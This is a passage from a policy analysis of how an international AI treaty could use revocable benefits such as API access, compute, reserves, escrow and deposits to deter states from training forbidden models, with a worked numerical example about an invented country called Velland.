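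The ruling made the retaliation legitimate, and the threat worked without the EU having to carry it out. But by then the American steel industry had been protected for well over a year, and Barrett suspects that this delay is why the United States broke the rules. An AI violator could finish three 100-day training runs in that time and would still have the models after it backed down. An AI treaty could make retaliation wait for a final ruling only if someone could stop the most dangerous activity before then.

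#### How much evidence

A demanding standard of proof lets more violators escape but harms fewer innocent recipients. The invented figures below assume a permanent cut-off of a service worth 2 a year more than the fallback:

| Standard of proof | Chance that a violator loses access | Chance that a compliant recipient loses access | Extra loss expected from breaching | Loss a compliant recipient expects |
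|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 70% | 15% | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Strong proof | 50% | 2% | 8.6 | 0.4 |

The stricter standard lets many more violators keep their access but reduces deterrence by only about an eighth, because deterrence depends on the difference between a violator's chance of losing access and a compliant recipient's. A compliant recipient's expected loss falls by almost nine-tenths, so it has much less reason to stay out of the treaty or build a substitute. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model in which punishing honest developers less often encourages an AI developer to join a scheme and follow its rules.

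Some of the best evidence will come from intelligence agencies that don't want to reveal how they got it. A few cleared panel members could examine it in secret, but a government that loses access because of secret evidence will say that the case was invented. Inspections partly solve this problem. If failing to admit inspectors within, say, ten days is itself a breach, the panel doesn't have to prove what was inside the building. The recipient will want limits on what inspectors can see, to keep them from stealing commercial or military secrets.

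In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks a standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. He recounts that in the June case, Amazon's chief executive passed the company's findings to the Treasury secretary, and it remained unclear whether any third party had validated them. He proposes a permanent US agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers, safeguards against industry capture, and eventually mutual recognition with allies. Such an agency would make American decisions more predictable. But a foreign recipient would still rely on the provider's own government, so a treaty would need something similar at the international level.

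### From notice to restoration

Notice gives a recipient a chance to explain itself, but eleven weeks of it, as in Cursor's case, would help a violator too. The parties could therefore freeze some services on the day they give notice. Large computing accounts would stop, and API use could continue but not grow, to prevent last-minute distillation. Full notice would apply only to services that don't help with the suspected breach. A sequence might look like this, with the time limits only as illustrations:

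| Stage | What triggers it | What stops | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, for up to 30 days | Inspectors report credible signs of a breach | Large computing accounts and any growth in API use | An innocent recipient loses up to a month of large-scale computing |
| Partial suspension | The panel finds a breach, or the recipient refuses an inspection | All training on rented chips, new models and joint research | A violator may accept this as the price of its forbidden model |
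| Full suspension | The breach continues 60 days after the finding | Everything except exempt uses | The provider loses the most revenue, so it is most likely to hesitate |

Penalties that start small are easier to carry out, and a mistake at the first stage does limited damage. But a government rushing to finish a forbidden project may not care about later penalties, and closing its tourism ministry's chatbot first would not slow the project. The order in which services are withdrawn should therefore depend on how much each one would help the project, as well as on how much its loss would hurt.

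#### Exempt uses

Patients shouldn't lose a service that reads their scans because their government trained a forbidden model. Exempting health care reduces the penalty, but it also makes the provider more willing to impose it. If the chances of detection and follow-through are 50% and 60%, as before, and the yearly advantage is 2, the expected loss from a breach is 0.3 × 9 × 2, or 5.4. If hospitals account for 30% of that advantage, exempting them reduces the advantage at stake to 1.4. But if the exemption also raises the chance of follow-through to 80%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 9 × 1.4, or about 5.0, so deterrence falls only slightly.

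Exempting hospitals would weaken the penalty much more if the government could run its other work through their accounts. To limit this, the provider could offer exempt users a tool that only reads medical scans instead of a general model, and cap their use near its pre-breach level. It would also need a list of exempt services from the start, because after a breach the government would have a strong incentive to claim that even its tax office is essential to public health.

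#### How long, and on what terms

If access returned as soon as a forbidden training run stopped, a government could finish the run and then regain access. It might promise to delete the model, but inspectors can't prove that no copy remains. The suspension therefore has to continue for some time after the breach ends. With the same advantage of 2 and a 50% chance of a cut-off, it would have to last six years to deter a breach worth 4, since the recipient's expected loss from five years is only about 3.7.

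A government that has permanently lost every revocable benefit has no further reason to cooperate. The treaty could suspend these benefits for eight years, and shorten the suspension to six if the violator admits inspectors, hands over its training records and dismantles the cluster it used. Six years would still deter a breach, and the two-year reduction would reward the violator for limiting the damage.

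The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how a penalty can fail when it depends on the violator's later consent. Barrett explains that a country exceeding its emission limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country would also have to agree to its limit for that period, so it could insist on one high enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the second target and carry the debt forward again. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a violator could negotiate the new limits on its own training that it must accept to regain access.

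The first freeze should end automatically unless the panel confirms it, so that a compliant recipient doesn't stay cut off because the members can't agree. After a finding of breach, the suspension should continue until the panel certifies that the violator has met the conditions. Otherwise, a powerful ally of the violator could end the suspension by blocking a vote to renew it.

Those conditions have to be public and complete before anyone breaks the rules. The Carnegie paper gives the opposite advice for American export policy. It recommends telling countries that they could get better access to chips, but not exactly which reforms would earn it, because vagueness preserves bargaining power. That may be sensible for a government seeking concessions, but in a treaty it would let the provider add unrelated demands just when the recipient most wants its access back.

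### Would the provider carry out the threat?

The Kyoto Protocol had another penalty, which Barrett thought other countries would often refuse to apply. Members could trade permits to emit greenhouse gases, and a country that broke its limit could lose the right to trade them. Suspending a large seller would reduce the supply and raise the price for buyers, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. Some members would gain in each case, so the penalty could also cause a quarrel among countries that had kept their promises.

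Cutting off a large AI customer would have similar effects. The provider's companies would lose revenue, and a rival outside the treaty might gain the customer. If the violator hosted data centres that other members used, those members could lose computing power too. According to the Carnegie article, if the United States restricted chips to the whole world, American cloud companies would lose foreign markets, allies might restrict joint research, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping to keep chipmaking machines out of China. A penalty against one proven violator should provoke a much weaker reaction, but a violator that makes chipmaking machines could retaliate in the same way.

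Whether the provider cuts off a violator depends partly on what it expects other recipients to learn from its response. Suppose it would lose 3 units of value by cutting off the violator and 10 from each breach by its twenty other recipients. If ignoring the first breach made each of them 2 percentage points more likely to follow, the provider's expected loss would be 20 × 0.02 × 10, or 4, so it would do better to cut off the violator. If the violator were also an ally that could do another 2 units of damage in return, the provider would lose 5 by cutting it off and would look for an excuse not to.

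Barrett observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Governments that fear severe penalties may also weaken the obligations during negotiations. In an AI treaty, they might raise the computing threshold or define a breach so narrowly that hardly anything counts as one.

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It provided for a ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Members had a reason to impose the ban, because production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, but according to Barrett they never had to. The treaty also paid developing countries' compliance costs from a fund that had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007. He adds that the circumstances were unusually favourable, since replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap and the companies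 that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes.

An AI treaty could partly copy the alignment of interests. If computing power is scarce, the withdrawn hours can go to compliant members at the same price, which maintains the provider's revenue and gives those members a reason to support the penalty. A third party should allocate the hours to reduce what Williamson called the expropriation hazard. The members could also share the cost of compensating companies for lost sales. The provider's parliament could pass a law in advance requiring its companies to act on the panel's findings. Anthropic obeyed a government order within hours in June 2026, so the political decision would probably take longer than company compliance, and such a law would mostly settle that decision before the breach.

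### Guaranteed supply for compliant states

The nuclear fuel market already has a protection against political cut-offs. In December 2010 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which manufacturers use to make fuel for most power reactors. The agency owns the reserve, and Kazakhstan hosts it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. It holds 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says is enough to power a large city for three years. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and a private American group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, paid for it.

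A state that loses its normal supply applies to the agency's director general, who checks the request against criteria the board approved in advance and keeps the board informed. If the state qualifies, it signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking. The plant then sends the uranium by train to a facility that converts it for use in fuel. The state may use it only for power-reactor fuel and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the agency agrees. These are the IAEA's five criteria, with a possible counterpart for a reserve of AI services:

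| The uranium bank's condition | A counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power station | The provider has stopped or degraded a service without a finding of breach |
| The state can't get the uranium from the market, another state or any other source | No other supplier offers a comparable service |
| The agency's latest report found no diversion of declared nuclear material | The latest inspection found no forbidden training |
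| The agency's board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state | The panel has made no finding that is still unresolved |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers the uranium supplied | The state accepts inspection of all its large computing clusters |

These conditions let the reserve protect compliant states without helping violators. India could not have used it to replace the American fuel for Tarapur, because India never accepted safeguards on all its facilities. Suppose the reserve makes up for four-fifths of the lost advantage. A compliant recipient that suffers a political cut-off then loses 0.4 a year instead of 2, just as it would with a substitute of its own. A violator can't draw on the reserve and still loses the full 2, so the expected loss from a breach in the compliance condition stays at 9 instead of falling to 1.8.

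The fourth condition is stricter for uranium than in the AI version suggested here. A state can lose its eligibility while the board is still considering a complaint against it. If an AI reserve had that rule, a hostile government could make an accusation, cut off the recipient and keep it out of the reserve for as long as the case lasted. Waiting for a finding of wrongdoing avoids this, but the reserve would supply some violators in the meantime. It could limit the harm by offering no large-scale training to a state under investigation.

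It is hard to judge how much the uranium bank reassures anyone. It became operational in December 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no state had asked for uranium since then. The bank may discourage suppliers from interrupting deliveries, or the ordinary market may have worked well enough. As the IAEA points out, the bank also leaves states free to develop their own fuel plants, which a government that is still worried can do.

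An AI reserve would be harder to run than a uranium reserve. Stored uranium keeps its value for decades, but a stored model can fall behind the market within a year, so providers would have to keep supplying new versions. Idle chips are also expensive, though the operator could rent them out and reserve the right to reclaim them at short notice. If the operator served twenty recipients of equal size and expected no more than two political cut-offs at once, it would need about a tenth of the recipients' total computing power. That would not be enough if an order like the one in June 2026 cut off every foreign user at once.

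The United States can apply export controls to some foreign-made chips and equipment produced with American technology. Even a reserve in a neutral country might therefore need American permission to replace its chips, unless the treaty and American law both exempted it.

#### Escrow and backup suppliers

Software companies use a related protection called escrow. A supplier deposits its source code, the human-readable text of a program, with an independent agent. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then maintain it or hire someone to do so. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code, and a careful customer asks the agent to check that the deposited code works.

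A treaty could have the provider deposit each new model in escrow for a backup operator. The model would be encrypted, and several states would hold parts of the key, much as they could share the power to sign chip licences. If the provider cut off a recipient without a finding of breach, enough of these states could together release the model to the operator, which would run it and give the recipient API access. Ordinary escrow would give the recipient the weights, turning a revocable service into an irrevocable transfer. Under this arrangement the recipient would never hold them, so the operator could still cut it off after a later breach.

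Depositing its best model would be a large risk for the provider, because a thief who obtained the deposit and the key would have that model. Governments also tend to guard frontier weights more closely as the weights become more important to security. Providers might agree to deposit only the previous generation, which would keep a tax authority working but be less useful to a cyber-defence agency. The deposit also has to be in place before a dispute, since a government willing to cut off an ally will presumably also stop its companies from sending a model to the ally's backup operator.

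A simpler protection is an agreement with a second supplier in another country. Nuclear fuel has such arrangements. Besides the uranium bank, Russia keeps a guaranteed reserve at Angarsk and Britain guarantees enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*. For an AI treaty, each supplier would have to promise to continue service if the other cut it off for political reasons, and to stop if the recipient was found in breach. France did only the first of these when it replaced the American fuel at Tarapur.

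All these arrangements need to define a cut-off to include gradual deterioration of service. A provider could keep the account open but leave the recipient on an old model or put its requests at the back of the queue. The treaty would need measurable promises, such as a maximum delay before members get each new model and a minimum share of requests that must succeed. A recipient could then draw on the reserve without proving what the provider intended.

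### What recipients can withhold in return

A recipient that controls something the provider needs doesn't have to depend only on the provider's restraint. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries whose market size or place in the AI supply chain gives them bargaining power. Their main example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in April 2025. Smaller countries could combine their markets. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit AI companies only if they meet common safety requirements. The same countries could agree to restrict a provider that cut off one of them without a finding of breach.

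Data centres can also give the host power over the provider. Raymond Vernon described the general pattern in foreign investment in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain". As Eden, Lenway and Schuler summarise it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), the first agreement favours the foreign company, but power moves to the host government as the company's assets become hostages. A mining company, for example, can threaten to go elsewhere before it builds a mine, but it can't take the mine with it afterwards.

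Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $3 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. It expects a profit of $5 billion. Once it has built the centre, the host introduces a tax of $2.5 billion a year. The company will now lose $7.5 billion on the project, but if it can't sell or move the equipment, it is better off staying and earning $0.5 billion a year than leaving and earning nothing. A company that foresees this may invest less, or start with a small site and expand only if the host behaves well. Starting small gives the host a reason to do so if it wants the later investment.

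AI chips give a host country less power over a company than a mine would, because the company can ship them out before a dispute becomes serious and they lose value quickly. After three or four years, the company has to decide whether to buy new chips, and it regains some of its original bargaining power because it can threaten to put them in another country. The building, power supply and network connections keep the company there for longer. A host can increase its hold by offering something scarce. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that cheap energy and accommodating regulation are making the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to the expansion of AI.

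The best time for a provider to obtain safety commitments is before it delivers the chips, because a host that already has them can refuse much more easily. American policy has partly followed this order. Under what Transformer calls "conditional compute sharing", approved foreign data centres get easier access to American chips but must first meet security standards, and the United States may also ask for site visits and commitments from the host government.

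This kind of counter-leverage can protect a violator as easily as a compliant recipient. A host caught running a forbidden project could threaten to seize the provider's data centre if it lost API access. A deposit can be more selective, because the provider would place money with a neutral bank and lose it only if the panel found that it had cut off a recipient without grounds. If the provider expected to gain 3 from a political threat and the panel would rule against it 80% of the time, the deposit would have to be at least 3.75 to deter it. The bank should spend forfeited money on replacement services rather than give the recipient cash, which might encourage it to provoke a cut-off.

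Deposits, reserves and backup suppliers matter most to countries with no large market, chip industry or data centres, because these countries have little to withhold in return. They are unlikely to get these protections unless they negotiate together before accepting the treaty's limits.

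## Building a benefit package and testing it with numbers

Before signing, a provider and a recipient can check whether a package of benefits would deter a breach. They estimate what the recipient would gain from a breach, list the benefits, estimate what the recipient could fall back on without them, and calculate its expected loss from a breach. If the loss is too small to deter a breach, they strengthen the package. They repeat the test each year. The example is Velland, an invented country of 30 million people with good universities, a few thousand AI chips and no chip industry. Values are in billions of dollars and are illustrative, so the differences between packages are more informative than the totals.

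### The gain from a breach and the chance of losing access

Suppose Velland would gain 4 units by secretly training a forbidden model. One unit comes from ignoring the treaty's limits and three from a temporary commercial and military lead. The value of the lead depends partly on how quickly inspectors would detect the breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning an AI race, and argues that near-real-time verification makes a large lead harder to build. Faster inspection can therefore both reduce the gain from a breach and make a cut-off more likely.

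Any estimate of this gain will be rough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and concedes that no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and strategic control. Negotiators can avoid relying on a single guess by calculating the largest gain at which the package would still deter a breach, then asking whether a breach could plausibly be worth more.

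In this example, a breach has a 0.5 chance of leading to a cut-off, because inspectors detect half of all breaches and the provider always acts on what they find. The detection rate used should be the lowest across the different kinds of inspection, because a state will cheat where detection is least likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret data centres, 80% of forbidden runs at declared sites and 50% of those on chips rented abroad, Velland would rent chips abroad, so the right figure is 50% rather than the average of 73%.

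There is little published evidence on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers it possible to detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but this is a single analysis and doesn't show how small a detectable site could be. A much smaller site could still break a strict treaty. The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 29 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

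A moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and resumes its own AI development. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is also worth 2.5 on average, so the country has no reason to prefer it. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Members that fear a catastrophe from a single forbidden model would want a much higher chance of discovery than deterrence alone requires.

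### The benefits and the fallback

The provider offers Velland API access, worth 4 a year, to a frontier model that is not sold to the public. Velland also wants a copy of the weights. Other possible benefits include metered compute, training, health tools and a place in a joint laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests something similar to the joint laboratory, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" whose membership and safe technology could be a reward for joining a governance regime.

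The value of a package isn't always the sum of the values of its separate benefits. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI resources depend on one another. Chips are worth little without engineers, as is API access without a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack. The provider should therefore estimate what Velland could do with the whole package.

The provider needs to forecast the fallback's value for each year of the suspension, since a substitute may improve or go out of date. It should normally count only the best substitute for each task. If an office could use either an open model worth 3 or an old copy of the weights worth 2, its fallback is worth 3, not 5.

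The suspension in this example begins one year after the breach and lasts three years. The discount factor is again 0.9, so losing 1 in each of those years is worth 2.439 today. To meet the compliance condition, the expected loss has to be at least 4:

| Velland's position after the cut-off | Loss in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Discounted total | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
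| API access gone, no fallback | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9.76 | 4.88 | Yes |
| API access gone, weights kept | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.78 | 3.39 | No |
| API access gone, open model worth 3 a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 | 1.22 | No |
| API access gone, weights kept, open model worth 3 a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 | 1.22 | No |

The second row assumes that the copied weights are worth 4 a year at the time of the breach and lose half their value each year, so they are worth 2, 1 and 0.5 in the three years of the suspension. That is enough to stop the threat of suspension from deterring a breach, even though the copy has lost most of its value by the end.

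In the last two rows it makes no difference whether Velland kept the weights, because the open model is better than the ageing copy in all three years. Withholding weights strengthens the penalty only when the copy would be better than anything else the recipient could get. A provider might still withhold the weights for other reasons, such as the risk of theft.

Negotiators who measure only today's fallback can approve a package that should fail. Suppose open models are worth nothing to Velland today but will gain 0.5 in value each year, while frontier access stays worth 4. A test based on today's fallback gives an expected loss of 4.88. Over the three years of the suspension, open models would be worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the expected loss is only 3.70. If the frontier model improved just as fast, its advantage would stay at 4 and the package would still work.

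### Filling the gap

In the open-model case, Velland's expected loss is 2.78 too small to deter a breach. Suppose the provider adds metered compute worth 3 a year more than anything Velland could rent elsewhere. The prospect of losing it adds 0.5 × 2.439 × 3, or 3.66, to the expected loss. This brings the total to 4.88 again, which is enough to deter a breach.

This sum assumes that Velland would lose the two services independently. If it planned to run the open model on the provider's machines, it would lose its fallback along with the compute, and the penalty would be larger. The compute should be for running models rather than training them, since Velland could keep any model it trained.

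In the retained-weights case the gap is only 0.609, and a deposit can close it. Velland places money with a neutral bank and forfeits it one year after a breach if the inspectors detect the breach. Each unit of deposit adds 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, to the expected loss, so Velland has to deposit about 1.35. If the bank paid no interest and Velland could have earned 5% elsewhere, the deposit would cost Velland about 0.07 a year while it complied.

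A deposit works best when the gap is small. In the open-model case, Velland would have to deposit about 6.2 to close the gap. That is more than eighteen months' worth of frontier access, for a service only slightly better than a free one.

Another option is better inspection, which would make the retained-weights package work without a deposit if it raised the chance of a cut-off from 50% to 59%. In Gan's model, this approach has a limit because neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost twice the model's baseline, the countries would not reach an agreement.

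The next table varies the chance of a cut-off, its length and the fallback. A figure of 4 or more deters the breach.

| Chance and length of the cut-off | No fallback | Open model worth 1 | Weights kept | Open model worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, three years | 3.90 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 0.98 |
| 50%, three years | 4.88 | 3.66 | 3.39 | 1.22 |
| 60%, three years | 5.85 | 4.39 | 4.07 | 1.46 |
| 100%, three years | 9.76 | 7.32 | 6.78 | 2.44 |
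| 50%, one year | 1.80 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 50%, five years | 7.37 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 1.84 |
| 50%, permanent | 18.00 | 13.50 | 16.36 | 4.50 |

The original package deters a breach by only a small margin. If the provider acted on only four out of five findings, the chance of a cut-off would fall to 40%, and even a recipient with no fallback would find the breach slightly worthwhile. An open model worth as little as 0.75 a year would also make the three-year suspension too weak.

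When the open model is worth 3, a three-year suspension of API access can't deter the breach, even if detection is certain. A fixed-length suspension would have to last 21 years to deter it, and Velland would have to believe that the provider would maintain it. The provider would do better to look for another benefit than to negotiate over a few extra years of suspension.

Lengthening a suspension increases the recipient's loss much more when its fallback is a copy of the weights. Losing access for three years hurts Velland less if it kept the weights than if it has an open model worth 1, but losing access for five years hurts it more, because the copy keeps losing value and the open model does not. A provider that has already handed over weights can therefore partly compensate by suspending access for longer, as long as the recipient finds nothing better to replace them.

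### Services first, transfers later

A recipient that has just joined has little to lose from a suspension, because its ministries do not yet rely on the service. Suppose API access will be worth 1 a year to Velland in its first two years as a member, 2.5 in the third and 4 from the fourth. If Velland breaks the treaty on the day it signs, the suspension covers its second, third and fourth years, and its expected loss is only 2.92. A deposit of 2.4 would cover the difference. If it breaks the treaty a year later, the suspension covers years worth 2.5, 4 and 4, and its expected loss is 4.20, so the bank can return the deposit after the first year.

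The provider should therefore start the revocable services early, so that the recipient comes to value them before it receives anything that would make losing them matter less. If Velland got the weights first, its ministries might build their systems around them and never depend on the API.

The promise of a transfer can also deter a breach until the provider delivers it. If Velland expects a research centre worth 2 next year and would lose it after a proven breach, the promise adds 0.9 to its expected loss. That amount drops to zero once the centre opens. As with chips delivered in instalments, a government might wait for the last delivery before breaking the rules. Before making each transfer, the provider should therefore check that the rest of the package would still deter a breach.

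Belfield puts the stages of his chip agreement in a similarly cautious order. Members would first set up a registry of advanced chips, then audit the chain of ownership and add security features to the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the safeguards system only in the last phase. If an AI treaty began with large deliveries and built its registry afterwards, its members' holdings would be unknown when their fallback first had to be calculated.

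For Velland, the schedule might look like this:

| Stage | Delivery | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | API access, health tools and safety methods | Velland pays the temporary deposit |
| After the first full inspection | Metered compute for running models, and a place in joint research | Inspectors have a list of Velland's large computing clusters |
| After several years | Training centres and older weights | The package still deters a breach once Velland has them |
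| Not planned | Current frontier weights | None, because Velland could keep using them after a breach |

Older weights are safest to deliver once the public can download an equally good model, because they then no longer improve Velland's fallback. They are also worth less as a gift by then. The provider can make them more useful by adapting them to Velland's language or public services, though Velland will keep those adaptations too.

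Velland may object that this order leaves it exposed, since it accepts the limits at once and gets the lasting benefits later. The guaranteed reserve described earlier would partly answer this objection. The provider can also provide some lasting benefits at the start, if they would do little harm should Velland later break the treaty.

### Gifts that a violator could keep

Before giving something it can't take back, a provider can ask whether it would regret the gift if the recipient later broke the treaty. It would probably regret giving the weights of a frontier model. It would be less likely to regret giving a tool that helps clinics diagnose tuberculosis, because patients would still benefit and the tool wouldn't help the recipient train a forbidden model.

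Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with benefits of this kind. They suggest digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health care, farming and public services, which have fewer dangerous uses than general-purpose models. These projects could also build trust and give both sides practice before they attempt something larger.

Gifts can help persuade a state to join. Suppose that in the first year Velland spends 1.5 on opening its data centres to inspectors and changing its laws, while API access is worth only 1. Its government would have to defend a loss of 0.5 to voters who have not yet seen much benefit. A health programme worth 1 would turn that loss into a gain of 0.5. The programme would not deter a later breach, but Velland might not join without it.

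Some gifts also make a revocable service more valuable. If a new fibre-optic network raised the value of API access from 3 to 4 a year, Velland's expected loss from a breach would rise from 3.66 to 4.88, even though the provider could not take the cables back. This works only if the network doesn't also give Velland access to an equally good service from a supplier outside the treaty.

The case for sharing safety methods is different because an accident with a forbidden model could also harm the provider. Governments already share some information for similar reasons. According to Dennis and colleagues, the United States gives other countries, including China, data on objects in space to prevent satellite collisions. Tools for defending computer networks or detecting new diseases could also protect countries other than the recipient.

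Gan estimates how much shared safety work could prolong an agreement. In one version of the model, both countries commit to the same amount of safety research during the pause and verify it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to them, which extends the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The calculation assumes that the weaker country returns to its own, less effective safety programme if it cheats. If it could keep using the shared methods, its forbidden model would be safer, which would make cheating somewhat more attractive. The provider might accept this because the violator would also be less likely to cause a disaster.

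Some safety methods are unsuitable to give to another country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could advance capabilities, because it also makes the model more useful. A method for checking that a data centre has not exceeded its computing limit would probably raise fewer concerns, unless sharing it revealed how to evade the check.

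### Yearly tests and signs of failure

An agreement can weaken even if every member complies. In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead when both pause, and computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of full compliance it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power. Inspectors therefore have to be able to detect a secret programme sooner as the pause continues. At the start, they can deter one if they would take 31 months on average to uncover it. Two years later they would have to uncover it in 15 months on average, but the countries are unwilling to pay for an average below 18.

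The 18.9 months before cooperation fails depend on values that Gan chose as illustrations, but the underlying problem would also affect Velland. As chips became cheaper, Velland could train a forbidden model more quickly, and its gain from a breach might rise. If the gain started at 4 and grew by 10% a year, it would be 4.84 after two years, just under the 4.88 that API access can deter without a fallback. After three years it would be 5.32, and the provider would have to add a benefit, improve inspections or ask for a deposit.

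Some changes are visible before the yearly test. Each has an innocent explanation, so none is evidence of a breach by itself:

| Sign | How it affects the calculation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Velland stockpiles chips, spare parts or model outputs | The fallback improves | It fears delays in supply |
| Ministries pay for a second supplier and test their systems on it | The fallback improves | They want protection from a political cut-off |
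| Velland leaves much of its API or compute quota unused | The service may be worth less than the provider assumed | Ministries are slow to adopt it |
| Velland asks to exchange services for cash or weights | It would lose less in a cut-off | It wants to depend less on foreigners |
| The provider delivers new models late or ignores small breaches | The service loses value, or the threat becomes less believable | Computing power is short, or diplomats want to avoid a quarrel |

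Suppose Velland uses only 60% of its API quota. If every request were equally valuable, access would be worth 2.4 a year instead of 4, and the expected loss would be 2.93 even without a fallback. The true loss is probably larger, because Velland would use its quota for the most valuable work first. The provider should find out which ministries stopped using the service and why, rather than offer a larger quota, which would not help.

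Belfield expects controls on chips to encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less computing power, and domestic chip production. In 2024, he considered smuggling fairly small and self-sufficiency years or decades away. Both judgements could go out of date during a treaty. More efficient training methods would be particularly hard to notice because Velland would not have to import anything.

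The provider should respond to these signs by repeating the calculation, not by punishing Velland. If having a second supplier were an offence, honest governments would hide their backup arrangements, and the provider would overestimate what they had to lose. The provider would do better to require members to report such arrangements and to promise not to hold the reports against them.

### When the breach replaces the benefit

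The calculation so far assumes that Velland's forbidden model gives it a lead but doesn't do the everyday work of the service it loses. A sufficiently good model could do both. Velland would then lose API access only until its own model was ready:

| When Velland's model can replace the API | Expected loss from a three-year cut-off | Expected loss from a permanent cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off begins | 0 | 0 |
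| After one year without access | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| After two years without access | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Never | 4.88 | 18.00 |

None of the first three cases deters a breach worth 4. Making the suspension permanent changes nothing, because Velland no longer needs the provider's model. The gain of 4 has to exclude the value of its replacement for that model, or the test would count that value twice.

Velland could have a replacement ready before a cut-off that begins a year after the breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve. Four months of building and a 100-day training run would take a little over seven months. But these times are for companies with experienced builders and ready access to chips. A mid-sized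 state working in secret would probably take much longer, while a major power with existing clusters could skip the construction.

Velland would still need chips to run its new model. If its secret cluster were too small to serve its hospitals and ministries, losing metered compute worth 3 a year would still add 3.66 to the expected loss, and a deposit of about 0.76 would supply the rest of the loss needed to deter a breach. If the cluster could also replace the rented machines, Velland would lose nothing when either service ended. The deposit alone would then have to deter the breach, so it would need to be about 8.9, more than two years' worth of frontier access.

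Stopping the run before it finishes is therefore more useful than a longer suspension. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a timetable of hours and days for its dispute procedure. If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. Giving up hardware would address the problem directly, because the forbidden model is of little use without machines to run it. But a government that has hidden its cluster may refuse to surrender it, and the other members would then need a way to force it to.

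The other members could also threaten to resume their own AI development. In Gan's model, this works only if they discover the secret programme before it catches up and would rather race than wait. When Gan uses risks from a scenario where an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe in the main example, the leading country prefers to keep waiting, so its rival has no reason to believe the threat. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, by which point a race is less dangerous.

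Where members have no technical means of stopping each other, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. A violator might lose trade, investment and partners in other agreements, as the government in Cole and Kehoe's model lost its workers' trust. These losses could be large for Velland, which imports its chips and much else. But Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI will continue to gain much from trading with states without it. A forbidden model that made its owner much less dependent on other countries would weaken this penalty too.

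In its yearly test, a provider can estimate how long each recipient would need to build a replacement and how soon inspectors would notice. Velland might need two years, and inspectors might notice within a few months, which leaves time to freeze its rented chips and stop the project. If a state could finish within weeks on its own clusters, the provider should count the threatened loss of API access as zero and check whether the remaining penalties are enough.
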